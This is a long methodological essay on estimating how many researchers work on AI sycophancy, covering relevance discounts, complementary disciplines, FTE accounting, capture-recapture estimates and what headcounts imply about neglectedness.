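Two other comments raise objections to a fixed discount. The first is that improving a field in general differs from working on a particular problem within it. Better general tools help with many problems at first, but as the field branches out, less of each year's progress helps with any given problem outside its main topics, so the discount should grow over time. The second is that most mainstream AI research is either neutral or advances capabilities more than safety. If faster capabilities progress increases the danger, some adjacent work does net harm, and its discount should be over 100%. Leech's formula can't produce a discount that high because it counts only the helpful part of capabilities work.

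### The comparison with animal welfare

Another objection is that academics do contribute, but this doesn't make the problem less neglected, because almost any cause is related to a large academic field. One commenter observed that many academics study animals, and that some of their research is relevant to farm animals or to which animals can feel. It would still be odd to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected.

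Todd similarly argued that most problems get indirect help, so including it makes AI safety look less neglected than another problem only if AI safety gets more of it. He added that the effect should be bigger for causes that appear very small. Adding 108 people nearly doubles a field of 110 but expands a field of 10,000 by only about 1%. AI safety might therefore lose some of its apparent advantage over climate change, but perhaps not over another tiny field.

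Leech accepted that if indirect help were uniform across causes, their ranking would stay the same. But he thought the absolute level mattered too, because people planning safety research need to know whether thousands of capable newcomers are about to join them. He had written in his post that existing academic work probably didn't change the priority of AI safety, because the field was still tiny compared with the investment in capabilities. He expected academics to do more safety work over time, however, and thought anyone who trusted this trend should account for it when setting priorities, since the problem would become much less neglected.

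The comparison is a good reply to anyone who measures effort by the size of a nearby field. It is less effective against Leech, whose filter is meant to remove people whose work is merely nearby. A well-designed filter would exclude a zoologist who studies how wolves hunt, since that work doesn't help caged hens, but it could keep one who studies whether fish feel pain, since a campaign for humane slaughter might need those findings.

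Leech was only partly right that thousands of newcomers might come from universities. He predicted that academic work on safety could eventually dwarf the dedicated community's. The commenter who raised animal welfare thought industry might get involved even if academia never did, and Leech later agreed that industry would be the bigger player. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, AI companies and well-resourced non-profits increasingly do the work of making AI models safe. A count that started from academic computer science today would miss many of the people doing this work.

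### Adjacent fields outside computer science

Leech's model covers only technical AI research. He wrote that work in social science could be just as relevant, but didn't try to estimate it. The fields adjacent to sycophancy include psychology, design and communication research, and his four fractions don't fit them. Psychologists, for example, don't divide their work into capabilities and safety. *SL* also doesn't apply if the aim is to protect people who use chatbots now, because the work doesn't have to carry over to AGI.

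Someone making the estimate could replace them with other fractions, such as the share of psychology that deals with persuasion or trust, and the share of those findings that also apply to flattery by a machine. But these would be guesses too, and small differences between them could change the count a lot. In a discipline of 100,000 people, a relevant share of 0.1% means 100 researchers and a share of 1% means 1,000. Product designers are also hard to count because many of them work for companies and publish nothing. Leech estimated that commercial AI research was about a tenth the size of academic research, but he based this on the number of papers.

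Better data could reduce these errors, but a single discount would still treat adjacent work as a weaker *substitute* for dedicated work. At an 80% discount, five hours from a psychologist equal one from a machine learning researcher who works directly on sycophancy. A team could then replace five psychologists with one such researcher and expect to make the same progress. That is reasonable if both are looking for the same thing, such as a way to make models more robust. But it makes no sense if the team needs to find out whether a chatbot's flattery made someone less willing to apologise and only the psychologists know how to run the experiment, because their work is then a *necessary component* of the solution.

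One commenter raised this distinction within technical research. Debate and amplification are two ways of using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, so neglecting one matters less if the other succeeds. Alignment and robustness are different, because a system probably needs both. Leech agreed and said he hadn't meant to imply that direct work was unnecessary.

The value of one kind of work can depend on another, as a dispute in the same comments shows. Formal methods are techniques for proving that a program meets a precise specification. A sceptical commenter pointed out that nobody has written a specification for "doesn't manipulate us", and argued that formal methods won't be much use to AI safety until someone does. On this view, the same hour of formal methods work would contribute almost nothing now but could contribute a great deal once that specification exists.

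*When causes multiply* offers a simple way to model such dependence, using the Cobb–Douglas function that economists apply to labour and capital. For sycophancy, let *E* be the number of machine learning researchers and *P* the number of psychologists. Then

progress = *K* × *E*^α × *P*^β

where *K* stands for everything else that affects progress, α is the percentage by which progress rises when *E* rises by 1%, and β is the same for *P*. With no psychologists there is no progress, however many engineers there are.

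The table compares this with Leech's approach for a team of 100 people, using illustrative values of *K* = 1 and α = β = 0.5. The two right-hand columns use different units, so only the direction of change within each column matters.

| Machine learning researchers | Psychologists | Effort added up, with an 80% discount | Progress if the inputs multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 92 | 30 |
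| 80 | 20 | 84 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

Replacing every psychologist with an engineer looks best if we add up discounted effort, but an even split looks best if we multiply instead. More generally, *When causes multiply* shows that the best ratio of engineers to psychologists is the ratio of α to β, so if α were ten times β, the team should have ten engineers for each psychologist.

In the multiplying model with α equal to β, one more psychologist is worth about *E*/*P* more engineers. That is nine engineers when there are 90 engineers and 10 psychologists, and one when the numbers are equal. It falls to a fifth of an engineer, which is Leech's discount, only when psychologists outnumber engineers five to one. A single discount is therefore most misleading when the adjacent discipline is scarce, because it gives its researchers less weight than engineers when the problem needs them most.

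The multiplying model is also flawed, and *When causes multiply* concedes that simply multiplying "isn't close to perfect either". Work on sycophancy has produced results even without psychologists, since Shapira and colleagues used machine learning alone to identify the conditions under which training makes it worse. Nobody has measured α or β, so the model replaces one unknown discount with two unknown exponents. A commenter on that post also argued that multiplication rarely matters between huge causes, because no single funder can change their totals by much, and that it matters more in narrow areas. Research on sycophancy is probably narrow enough for a few extra psychologists to change the balance.

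Even the multiplying model can overstate the value of partial progress. *Against neglectedness* points out that some work yields little or no benefit until every part is in place. A reliable test for harmful flattery protects nobody if the people who train the chatbot never use it, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests.

A large adjacent field doesn't guarantee that the necessary component is in place. Thousands of psychologists may study persuasion and apology, but *P* should include only work that is applied to the problem. Old research can count, for example when an engineer reads about an experiment and designs a better test because of it. A psychologist whose findings no one applies to chatbots adds nothing to *P* for now, though she may be the easiest person to recruit.

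## A worked count for a problem that crosses fields

Counting the people who work on sycophancy takes five steps: define the problem, choose sources, remove duplicates, assign shares of time and report a range. The definition needs the most care because it determines who can be found in the later steps.

### Deciding what counts as sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and finds that researchers use "sycophancy" for quite different behaviours. It sorts these by what the model responds to and by whether the sycophancy is explicit, such as open agreement or praise, or implicit, through framing, omission or tone. The table shows how many papers study each behaviour, and a paper can be counted under more than one.

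| What the model responds to | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that someone can check | 44 | 11 |
| Opinions and values | 30 | 16 |
| The user's abilities and character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

A count would start from 44 papers if sycophancy means giving in to a user's factual error, but from only one if it means quietly lowering standards to protect a user's pride. Ye and colleagues may have missed other teams that study the second behavior, because they included only papers that use the word "sycophancy" and didn't try to find them all.

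Two tests of sycophancy can give opposite results. SycEval, which measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranks it as the least. The people who built these tests may be working on two different problems, and counting them together could overstate the effort on each.

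Asking one expert wouldn't settle where the boundary lies. Ye and colleagues had 106 researchers rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours were. Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average of all 106 had a reliability of 0.960. By the usual formula relating reliability to the number of raters, about 18 experts would be enough to reach 0.8. A panel of that size could decide borderline cases much more consistently than one person, though its average would still hide real disagreement.

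Search terms can exclude whole disciplines. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe computer scientists, HCI researchers and communication scholars as treating sycophancy separately. Communication scholars rarely use the word "sycophancy" but have long studied "flattery" and "ingratiation". A search for "sycophancy" alone would probably miss earlier experiments in which people responded well to a computer's flattery even when they recognised it as insincere. Adding "flattery" would find them, but also many studies of employees praising their bosses, which someone would have to remove by hand.

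The boundary is different again in proposed laws. According to Ye and colleagues, California bill SB 1119 defines excessive sycophancy by its likely effect on the user's autonomy and decisions. Under that definition, researchers who study dependence on chatbots might count even if they have never measured how often a chatbot agrees with people.

A count could include people whose work in 2026 aims to measure, explain or reduce sycophancy, defined broadly to include flattery and validation as well as agreement. It would list adjacent staff separately, such as designers whose choices affect flattery but who don't have that aim.

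### Finding people and removing duplicates

Each source covers some kinds of people better than others. Publication databases cover academics, company websites and staff profiles list some industry researchers, and grant records can include people who have started work but not yet published. The search also has to include psychology journals and HCI conferences, which the conference studies of AI safety left out.

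Ye and colleagues searched Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library, arXiv and OSF, a site where many psychologists post papers. These sources are a good starting point for finding academics. For their survey, they emailed the authors they had found, approached researchers on related topics such as personalisation, asked respondents to nominate others, and invited sign-ups on social media. Of the 106 respondents, 84% worked in academia and 68% were in the United States. These percentages cover only the people who answered, and company staff may have been harder to reach or less free to reply.

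The same person can appear on several lists, perhaps as "M. Chen" at a university and "Mei Chen" at a company. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to measuring research and development, warns that adding up institutions' headcounts counts such a person twice. The total is then the number of jobs rather than people.

Matching names by computer helps but introduces errors. Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000), in *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, discuss lists of people with diabetes on which wrong or mistyped details hide true matches. Researchers who change their surnames or spell them differently in English would cause the same problem. A rule that accepts loose matches makes the opposite error of merging two people with similar names. Comparing employers and co-authors as well as names should reduce both errors.

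### Turning people into working time

The *Frascati Manual* recommends collecting both headcount and FTE. Counting only people whose main job is research misses the work of those who do it part of the time, but counting each of those people as a full-time researcher exaggerates the effort. The manual defines FTE as the hours a person actually spends on research in a given period, divided by the conventional working hours for that period. Nobody can exceed one FTE in a year, however long their hours. For headcount, the manual recommends using the number on a fixed date rather than a running total for the year, which is more likely to count people twice.

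Two of the manual's examples show how the shares multiply. A full-time employee who spends 40% of their time on research and works only half the year contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 FTE. A part-time employee who works 40% of normal hours and spends 60% of them on research for half the year contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 FTE.

University staff are harder to measure because they combine research with teaching and administration. Where other surveys or records don't show how they divide their time, the OECD recommends a time-use survey of individual researchers rather than the university administration. Researchers report their contracted hours and the percentages of their time they spend on research, teaching and other work, counting research administration as research. The answers should represent the whole year, for example by covering one typical week with lectures and one without, and the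 survey should take place at least every five years.

The choice of weeks can matter a lot. Imagine a lecturer who spends 25% of her time on research in 30 teaching weeks and 60% in the other 16 working weeks. Her average for the year is

(30 × 0.25 + 16 × 0.60) / 46 = 0.37

A survey that asked only about a teaching week would put her share a third too low.

That share covers all her research. If she spends half her research time on sycophancy, she adds 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.19 FTE, to the count. Ordinary time-use surveys don't record how researchers divide their research time among topics, so whoever is counting has to ask her or guess from her publications. Publications are a poor guide, because an experiment with hundreds of participants may take far longer than a theoretical paper and still produce only one article.

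### One example with three totals

The following numbers are made up. Suppose the search finds 25 people who work on sycophancy full-time, 150 who give it 20% of their time, and 1,000 adjacent staff who give it 2%.

| Group | People | Share of time | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time specialists | 25 | 100% | 25 |
| Part-time researchers | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| Adjacent staff | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Total | 1,175 | | 75 |

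From the same data, one person could truthfully report that 25 people work on sycophancy, another that the effort amounts to 75, and a third that 1,175 people are involved. The largest figure is 47 times the smallest.

The count of 25 specialists shows how many people have made this problem their job. They are the most likely to train newcomers and to keep working on the problem when part-timers have to turn to other duties. The 75 FTE figure measures the total amount of work, so a funder should use it to compare sycophancy with another problem. The headcount of 1,175 is useful to someone who has written guidance on flattery and wants to know how many people should read it.

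The *Frascati Manual* leaves out anyone who spends less than 0.1 FTE on research (about 20 working days a year), so that tiny contributions don't inflate the totals. The adjacent staff in the example spend about four days each on sycophancy, so this rule would remove them, leaving 175 people and 55 FTE.

But the manual applies this threshold to all of a person's research, not to a single topic. A designer who does user research all year would easily pass it and might still spend only four days on flattery. Applying the threshold to one topic removes more than a quarter of the work in the example, so a careful count would give totals with and without the threshold.

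A range should express uncertainty about one quantity, so the count should not be reported as "between 25 and 1,175 people", because those two figures measure different things. If the two guessed shares of time could each be anywhere from half to double the stated value, the total lies between 50 and 125 FTE. If the number of adjacent staff could also be anywhere from 500 to 2,000, the range widens to between 45 and 165 FTE.

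A relevance discount should come after these steps, on its own line. An 80% discount on the adjacent staff would reduce their contribution from 20 FTE to 4 and the total to 59. But if the counter chose the 2% share because most of a designer's work has little to do with flattery, the discount would apply that judgement a second time.

### Estimating how many people the lists missed

*The applications of capture-recapture models to epidemiological data* explains that merging lists and removing duplicates tends to give too low a total, because it misses anyone who is on none of the lists. *Capture-recapture* estimates the number of people missed from how much the lists overlap. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then catch a second batch and see how many already have marks. Loe and Jensen (2015), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, propose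 the same method for deciding when a search for relevant papers has gone far enough.

Take one list of 120 sycophancy researchers from conference papers and another of 80 from journals, with 24 names on both. The conference list contains 24 of the 80 journal authors, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of everyone else, the total is 120 / 0.3 = 400. In general,

total = (size of list A × size of list B) / number on both

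The lists name 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different people, so the formula implies that 224 are missing. The basic formula is biased when samples are small, which Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2025), in *Bias Correction in Multiple Systems Estimation*, say can matter substantially. A common correction by Chapman adds one to the overlap when calculating the missing people:

missing = (96 × 56) / (24 + 1) ≈ 215

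where 96 people are only on the first list and 56 only on the second. The corrected total is about 391. Even if the method's assumptions all hold, the 95% interval runs from roughly 280 to 500.

The result is a headcount, so converting it to FTE requires an estimate of how much time each person spends on the problem. If the 224 missing people each spent 20% of their time on sycophancy, they would add about 45 FTE. They might well spend less, since people on neither list have probably published less on the subject.

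Hammond, Smith and van der Heijden (2025), in *Dual system estimation using mixed effects loglinear models*, set out five assumptions behind the two-list method:

- nobody joins or leaves the population between the lists;
- the counter matches names perfectly;
- on at least one list, everyone has the same chance of appearing;
- being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other;
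- neither list contains people who don't belong there.

A count of sycophancy researchers could easily break all five. People enter the field every month, and a paper that mentions sycophancy in passing may put its authors on a list by mistake. Mismatched names change the estimate a lot because the overlap is small. If the counter missed 4 of the 24 matches, the estimate would rise from 400 to 480.

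### When disciplines publish in separate places

The fourth assumption, independence, causes the most trouble for an interdisciplinary problem. If people on one list are less likely to be on the other, the method overestimates the number of people missing from both, as *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains. Machine learning researchers mostly publish at conferences and psychologists mostly in journals, so a conference list and a journal list will share few names even if each covers its own discipline well.

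In the made-up example below, the true total is 400, divided equally between the two disciplines.

| | Machine learning researchers | Psychologists | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| On the conference list | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| On the journal list | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| On both lists | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Estimated number | 200 | 200 | 800 |

The lists are the same length as before, but they share only 12 names, so the formula gives 800, twice the true figure. The overlap is low because few people in either discipline publish in the other's venues. A low overlap may therefore show how little the disciplines mix rather than how many people work on the problem.

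The usual partial remedy is to make a separate estimate for each discipline and add them up. This gives exactly 400 in the example, because the two lists are independent within each discipline. With real data, someone has to assign each researcher to a discipline, which is hardest for people who work in both. Psychologists who study language models may also publish in different places from other psychologists, which would make the lists dependent again.

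Splitting the lists also leaves very few matches in each group. If machine learning had four shared names instead of five, its estimate would rise from 200 to 250. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* attributes its wide margins of error to low overlap. If lists of 120 and 80 people shared no names, the basic formula would divide by zero, while Chapman's correction would give a total of 9,800 people.

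Hammond and colleagues tested a method that estimates each small group partly from the other groups' data. In their simulations, it had only slightly less error than estimating each group separately. They also cite advice to use such models when there are more than about ten groups, and sycophancy research probably involves fewer disciplines than that.

Dependence can also make the estimate too low. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, the French doctors who record a diagnosis in hospital data are often responsible for reporting it elsewhere too, so the same cases tend to appear in both places. The expert survey by Ye and colleagues is similarly connected to their literature review. They began recruiting by emailing the reviewed papers' authors, and 47 of the 106 respondents were such authors. This inflates the overlap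 between authors and respondents, so treating them as two independent lists would give too small a total.

Well-known researchers are likely to appear on every list, which also lowers the estimate. This effect and the effect of separate venues could both be present in the same count, and we can't tell from two lists which is larger. Two lists give only three numbers (the people only on A, only on B and on both), and the formula uses all three, so no data are left to check whether the lists are independent.

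A third list makes some checks possible, because statisticians can fit models in which particular pairs of lists depend on each other. Researchers in the Afghan study could choose from eight such models. Wesson (2022) warns in *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection* that the wrong model can give incorrect and even implausible totals. If two reasonable models give 300 and 900, researchers should report both totals.

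The estimate of 400 covers only people who had some chance of appearing on a publication list. It leaves out people who never publish, such as a company psychologist whose reports stay inside the company, and adding more lists would not change that.

### People who are hard to classify

Job titles are little help in classifying trust and safety staff, who enforce a company's rules against harmful use. The *Frascati Manual* classifies people by what they do, not by title, qualifications or seniority. Someone who reads troubling conversations to design a test for flattery is therefore doing research, unlike a colleague who removes spam. A third colleague who spends all day answering complaints about flattery is working on the problem but not doing research, so a count of everyone working on sycophancy should list that person separately, under operations.

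The same rule helps decide which support staff to count. The manual includes an accountant who works only for one research team, but not a general accounts department that serves many. A count for a trial on flattery would therefore include someone who recruits its participants but not the university's personnel office.

An average doesn't show how many product designers work on flattery. If a thousand designers spend an average of 2% of their time on it, each might spend four days a year, or 20 might work on it full-time while the other 980 never think about it. Both cases come to 20 FTE, but the headcount is 1,000 in the first and 20 in the second. A survey should therefore ask how many designers spent more than a few days on the problem, as well as how long they spent on average.

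Doctoral students often do much of the research. The manual counts students who receive a salary or grant for research as researchers, but excludes the time they spend on coursework. Its guidance on students without funding is more cautious because they may contribute little to their university's research. That caution makes sense for national statistics, but a count for a single problem could reasonably include an unfunded thesis on flattery, since it is still work on the problem. A supervisor's time counts only if she is in effect directing a research project, not if she is teaching methods or correcting drafts.

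Company researchers who don't publish may be the largest gap in the count. The manual recommends collecting staff numbers directly from employers, but leading AI companies declined to give theirs when Olson asked how many people worked on safety. Profiles and job advertisements can identify some of these researchers, but a profile that says only "research engineer" doesn't show whether the person works on sycophancy. The count should list the rest as "unknown", with a guess beside it if the counter has grounds for one, because omitting them would treat their number as zero.

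AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, don't fit the definition of FTE. A hundred copies running day and night would log 16,800 hours a week. At 40 hours per full-time job, that is 420 FTE, even if they produced nothing useful. The 2015 manual doesn't discuss such agents, but its rule for a replaceable agency clerk could apply to them. If the staffing agency can replace the clerk without asking the research team, the clerk's cost counts as research spending but the clerk isn't included in the staff total. Treating agents the same way would mean reporting what they cost and counting only the people who direct them and check their work. If agents make those people faster, the FTE total will understate how much the research has grown.

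### Whether official staff figures help

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to publish how many people they assign to content moderation, broken down by official EU language. These figures are little use for counting staff whose work relates to sycophancy, because the law defines content moderation as dealing with material that users provide, and a chatbot's flattery comes from the company's own system. A social network could report thousands of moderators, none of whom work on its chatbot's behaviour, and the engineers who do would not be counted.

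Adding up the moderators listed for each language could also count some people twice, because a moderator who works in German and Dutch may appear under both. The disclosures are still a useful precedent because they show that companies can count staff by function when the law requires it. A similar rule could require AI companies to report how many full-time-equivalent staff they assign to testing how their models treat users.

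General research statistics are too broad to count the people working on one problem. The European Commission breaks down research staff by position, sector, education, sex, region and field of research. Computer science falls under natural sciences and psychology under social sciences. A team of computer scientists and psychologists studying sycophancy would therefore be split between two very large totals, with nothing to show that they work on the same problem.

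### What a published count should disclose

The OECD encourages statisticians to publish, with their results, the shares of time they used and which figures they applied them to. A count for a single safety problem should also be published with its definition and sources, because these vary more than in official statistics. The table lists the minimum to publish, filled in for the illustrative count.

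| What to disclose | Entry for the illustrative count |
|---|---|
| Definition | Work that aims to measure, explain or reduce excessive agreement, flattery or validation by AI models |
| Date | Headcount on 1 October 2026, FTE for the whole year |
| Sources and search terms | Each database and company website, with "sycophancy", "flattery" and "ingratiation" |
| Rule for duplicates | Same name plus a shared employer or co-author |
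| People and FTE by group | 25 people (25 FTE), 150 people (30 FTE), 1,000 people (20 FTE) |
| Shares of time and their origin | 100%, 20% and 2%, all assumed |
| Threshold or discount | None (55 FTE without people under 0.1 FTE) |
| Range and what it covers | 45–165 FTE, for uncertain shares and an uncertain number of adjacent staff |
| Known omissions | Unpublished company researchers, AI agents and anyone else missing from the lists |

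Whoever does the count should also publish the list where privacy allows. Readers found the duplicate entry in McAleese's roster only because he had published it organisation by organisation. If naming individuals is a problem, the number of people at each organisation is enough for someone who works there to notice a mistake. Publishing the shares also lets readers substitute their own estimates. A designer who thinks 4% is more realistic than 2% can see that the total would be 95 FTE.

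## What a headcount does and does not show about neglectedness

A count of 75 FTE working on sycophancy doesn't by itself show how much a 76th would achieve. To judge that, funders and career advisers often rate a problem by its scale, neglectedness and tractability (how readily extra work produces progress). Coefficient Giving created this framework. 80,000 Hours and Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave it a mathematical form.

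### How the three factors multiply

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the factors so that their product is the good one more person would do:

good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

The brackets are, in order, scale, tractability (which 80,000 Hours calls solvability) and neglectedness. The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra person.

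If *R* people work on a problem, adding one more increases the workforce by 100/*R* per cent, which is 2% for 50 people and 0.2% for 500. Suppose that two problems have workforces of these sizes, that solving either would be equally valuable, and that doubling the workforce on either would solve 10% of it. An extra person then does ten times as much good on the problem with 50 people.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a factor of ten. It is reasonably confident that one problem is more pressing than another only when their totals differ by at least four points, or a factor of 100. The choice of whom to count can shift a score by most of that amount. The illustrative sycophancy count ranged from 25 to 1,175 people, a 47-fold difference, which equals 3.3 points.

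A narrow definition can also make a problem look neglected. Ye and colleagues found only one paper on models that quietly lower their standards to protect a user's pride, but that behaviour presumably causes only part of sycophancy's harm. 80,000 Hours therefore advises using the same definition of a problem when estimating its scale and its neglectedness.

### Logarithmic returns

The formula is true of any problem, because its terms cancel. To infer from a small *R* that one more person would add much, someone also has to assume how progress depends on resources. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic:

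progress = *k* × ln(*R*), so the value of one more person ≈ *k* / *R*

where *k* reflects how important and tractable the problem is. Each doubling adds the same amount of progress, whether the field grows from 10 people to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. If a counter finds 50 people where there are really 500, the estimated value of one more comes out ten times too high.

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applies this to fields with many separate problems. If a field has about as many problems that take 1 to 10 years of work as problems that take 10 to 100, and people solve the easy ones first, each tenfold increase in total effort solves about the same number of additional problems. The argument requires that harder problems don't bring systematically larger benefits, and that no single discovery outweighs the rest.

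Returns to effort stay roughly logarithmic even when people can't tell which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt modelled 200 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, with effort divided equally among the unsolved ones. Doubling the total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of further work by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of 2 expected under logarithmic returns.

Historical data give some support for diminishing returns to research. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, the pattern logarithmic returns would produce. The evidence from computer chips is more disputed. NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* reports that keeping up their exponential improvement is about 18 times harder than it was in 1971, but this figure compares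 research effort with percentage growth. In a discussion below the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, the post's author calculates that each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as in the early 1970s. Absolute gains are the relevant measure for someone who cares how many people a project helps, so the chip data are weak evidence that extra researchers do less good.

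Bloom et al. (2020), who made the chip estimate, also consider that returns may fall within each line of research while new lines keep opening. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring such returns, warns that good data on inputs and outputs may be lacking. Logarithmic returns are a reasonable default, but nobody has measured the returns to AI safety research.

Young fields may follow a different curve. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. If progress is proportional to √*R*, the value of one more person is proportional to 1/√*R*, so a tenfold error in the headcount changes the estimate of that value by a factor of only about 3.2.

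A headcount may also measure the wrong thing, because it records this year's effort and not the work already done. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) considers a single problem that someone might solve all at once. If one funder pays for all the research, the value of an extra unit of research is proportional to *B*/*z*, where *B* is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner and *z* is all the research done so far. A field of fifty people that has always grown by 25% a year has done about 250 person-years of work, while one of the same size that has always grown by 5% a year has done about 1,050. By this formula, the first field is about four times as neglected.

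When other people also fund the problem and will keep increasing their spending, Cotton-Barratt arrives at a formula that uses annual resources instead. He tries it on nuclear fusion, assuming annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's:

0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × ln 100) ≈ $22 of benefit per extra dollar

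If annual spending were really $50 billion, the answer would fall to $2.20. If success required 1,000 times today's total instead of 100 times, the answer would fall only to about $14.50, because it depends on the logarithm of that multiple. A tenfold error in the count therefore changes the answer far more than a tenfold error in the guess about difficulty, provided that a solution is possible at all.

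### From "few people" to "one more would add much"

The inference from a small headcount to a large benefit needs four premises:

- the count captures the resources that matter;
- each person adds less than the one before;
- the field will not soon fill up;
- people stay away for some reason other than intractability.

Ageing research shows how a headcount can miss relevant resources. Few people work directly on preventing the causes of ageing, but 80,000 Hours thinks most of the progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. It says that counting only direct effort is fine if paired with a lower tractability estimate, because doubling a small part of the total effort solves less of the problem.

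The reply works if someone makes the adjustment. Suppose 75 FTE work on sycophancy, only 25 of them specialists, and doubling the 75 would solve 10% of the problem, or 0.13% per added person. Under logarithmic returns, adding 25 specialists to the 75 would solve 4.2%, or 0.17% per person, which is reasonably close. But someone who counted only the 25 and still assumed that doubling them would solve 10% would get 0.4% per person, three times the first figure. Adjusting correctly requires a rough estimate of the indirect effort, which counting only specialists was meant to avoid. Even then, the calculation treats specialists and adjacent staff as interchangeable, which is wrong if the adjacent work is a necessary component.

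Whether a field stays neglected depends partly on why people neglected it. *Neglectedness is not enough* argues that neglect caused by poor reasoning is less stable than neglect caused by a lack of empathy, because people have an incentive to correct their mistakes. Society devoted more resources to climate change and AI, for example, as the threats became clearer. If a field of 50 people grows by 25% a year and returns are logarithmic, the value of one person's work, averaged over a 20-year career, is only a quarter of what the first year's headcount suggests.

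That matters to a student choosing a specialty, but hardly at all to a funder making a one-year grant. Early work can also be worth more because people benefit from it sooner, and it may attract the people who join later. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that other funders don't react to a contribution, but he accepts that they could give more or less in response.

The most serious doubt is that few people may work on a problem because little can be done about it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes hypothetical well-informed funders who share the same values and put each dollar where it does the most good. They would move money between problems until an extra dollar did equal good on every problem they funded, and would give nothing to problems where even the first dollar did less. A problem with 10 people would then be no better a choice than one with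 100, and a problem with nobody would be worse than either.

Real funders are less rational than that, but a headcount may still carry information that the framework's separate tractability score misses. If two problems look equally tractable and one has ten times as many people working on it, those people may know something the scorer doesn't. Abandoned attempts are also hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who can't tell whether a failure came from a bad idea or a hard problem. If three groups have tried to reduce sycophancy and given up, a fourth may need only a better method, or may fail for the same reason.

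The best reply is to find a cause of neglect unrelated to the work's value. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* suggests looking for problems that other funders value less than you do, and 80,000 Hours says academia is especially likely to neglect new fields and those between two disciplines. Several such causes apply to interdisciplinary safety problems, including narrow funding priorities and lower success rates for proposals that cross disciplines. But the gap in success rates in the Australian grant data is too small to explain severe neglect by itself, so intractability remains a possibility.

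### When the first team is worth more than its members

The remaining premise, that each person adds less than the one before, is least likely to hold when almost nobody works on a problem. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas (2020) writes that he had treated the near-total neglect of issues such as fish used as bait and rodents fed to pet snakes as an advantage, but later realised it was also a disadvantage. The first people to work on such an issue have no earlier research to build on, no mentors and usually no organisation to join, and they have to persuade donors to care about something unfamiliar.

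The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in the discussion of that post, describes the result as an S-curve. Returns rise while people work out what is useful to do, then fall once they have taken the best opportunities. In another passage quoted there, Todd explains that a small charity's fifth employee can easily contribute more than its fourth, because a larger staff can specialise and fixed costs such as legal registration are spread over more work.

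In a competitive market, firms tend to grow out of this stage. A firm that becomes more efficient as it expands can cut its prices and take customers from its rivals, until further growth no longer makes it more efficient. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* points out that charities and research groups may not outgrow this stage in the same way, because donors can't easily tell which of them would become more efficient with a larger budget. A field could therefore spend years being too small to work well.

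Problems that need several disciplines have another source of increasing returns. In the made-up example below, reducing sycophancy takes an engineer to change the training, a psychologist to measure the effect on users and a designer to change the product. A specialist without a complete team produces 1 unit of progress, while the first complete team produces 10. The second team produces 7 because the first has taken the best project.

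| Person added | Total progress | Added by this person |
|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 1 | 1 |
| First psychologist | 2 | 1 |
| First designer | 10 | 8 |
| Second engineer | 11 | 1 |
| Second psychologist | 12 | 1 |
| Second designer | 17 | 5 |

The first team is worth 10 units, although its members would produce only 3 separately. Returns diminish with each added team, but not with each added person. How much a sixth person adds also depends on who the other five are. The sixth person in the example adds 5 units, but a sixth engineer joining five other engineers would add at most 1.

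In an empty field, a funder who can pay one salary gets 1 unit, while a funder who can pay three gets 10, or 3.3 per salary. For this reason, one commenter on Šimčikas's post proposes measuring neglectedness against an investment of a stated size. Set-up costs may use up a small grant, while a larger one would have money left over.

A lone specialist's value also depends on whether others join her. A psychologist who starts work in an empty field might produce 1 unit of progress alone, or 10 units if an engineer and a designer join her. If there is a 30% chance that they will, the expected progress is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 units. Only part of that should be credited to her, because the other two would give up other work to join.

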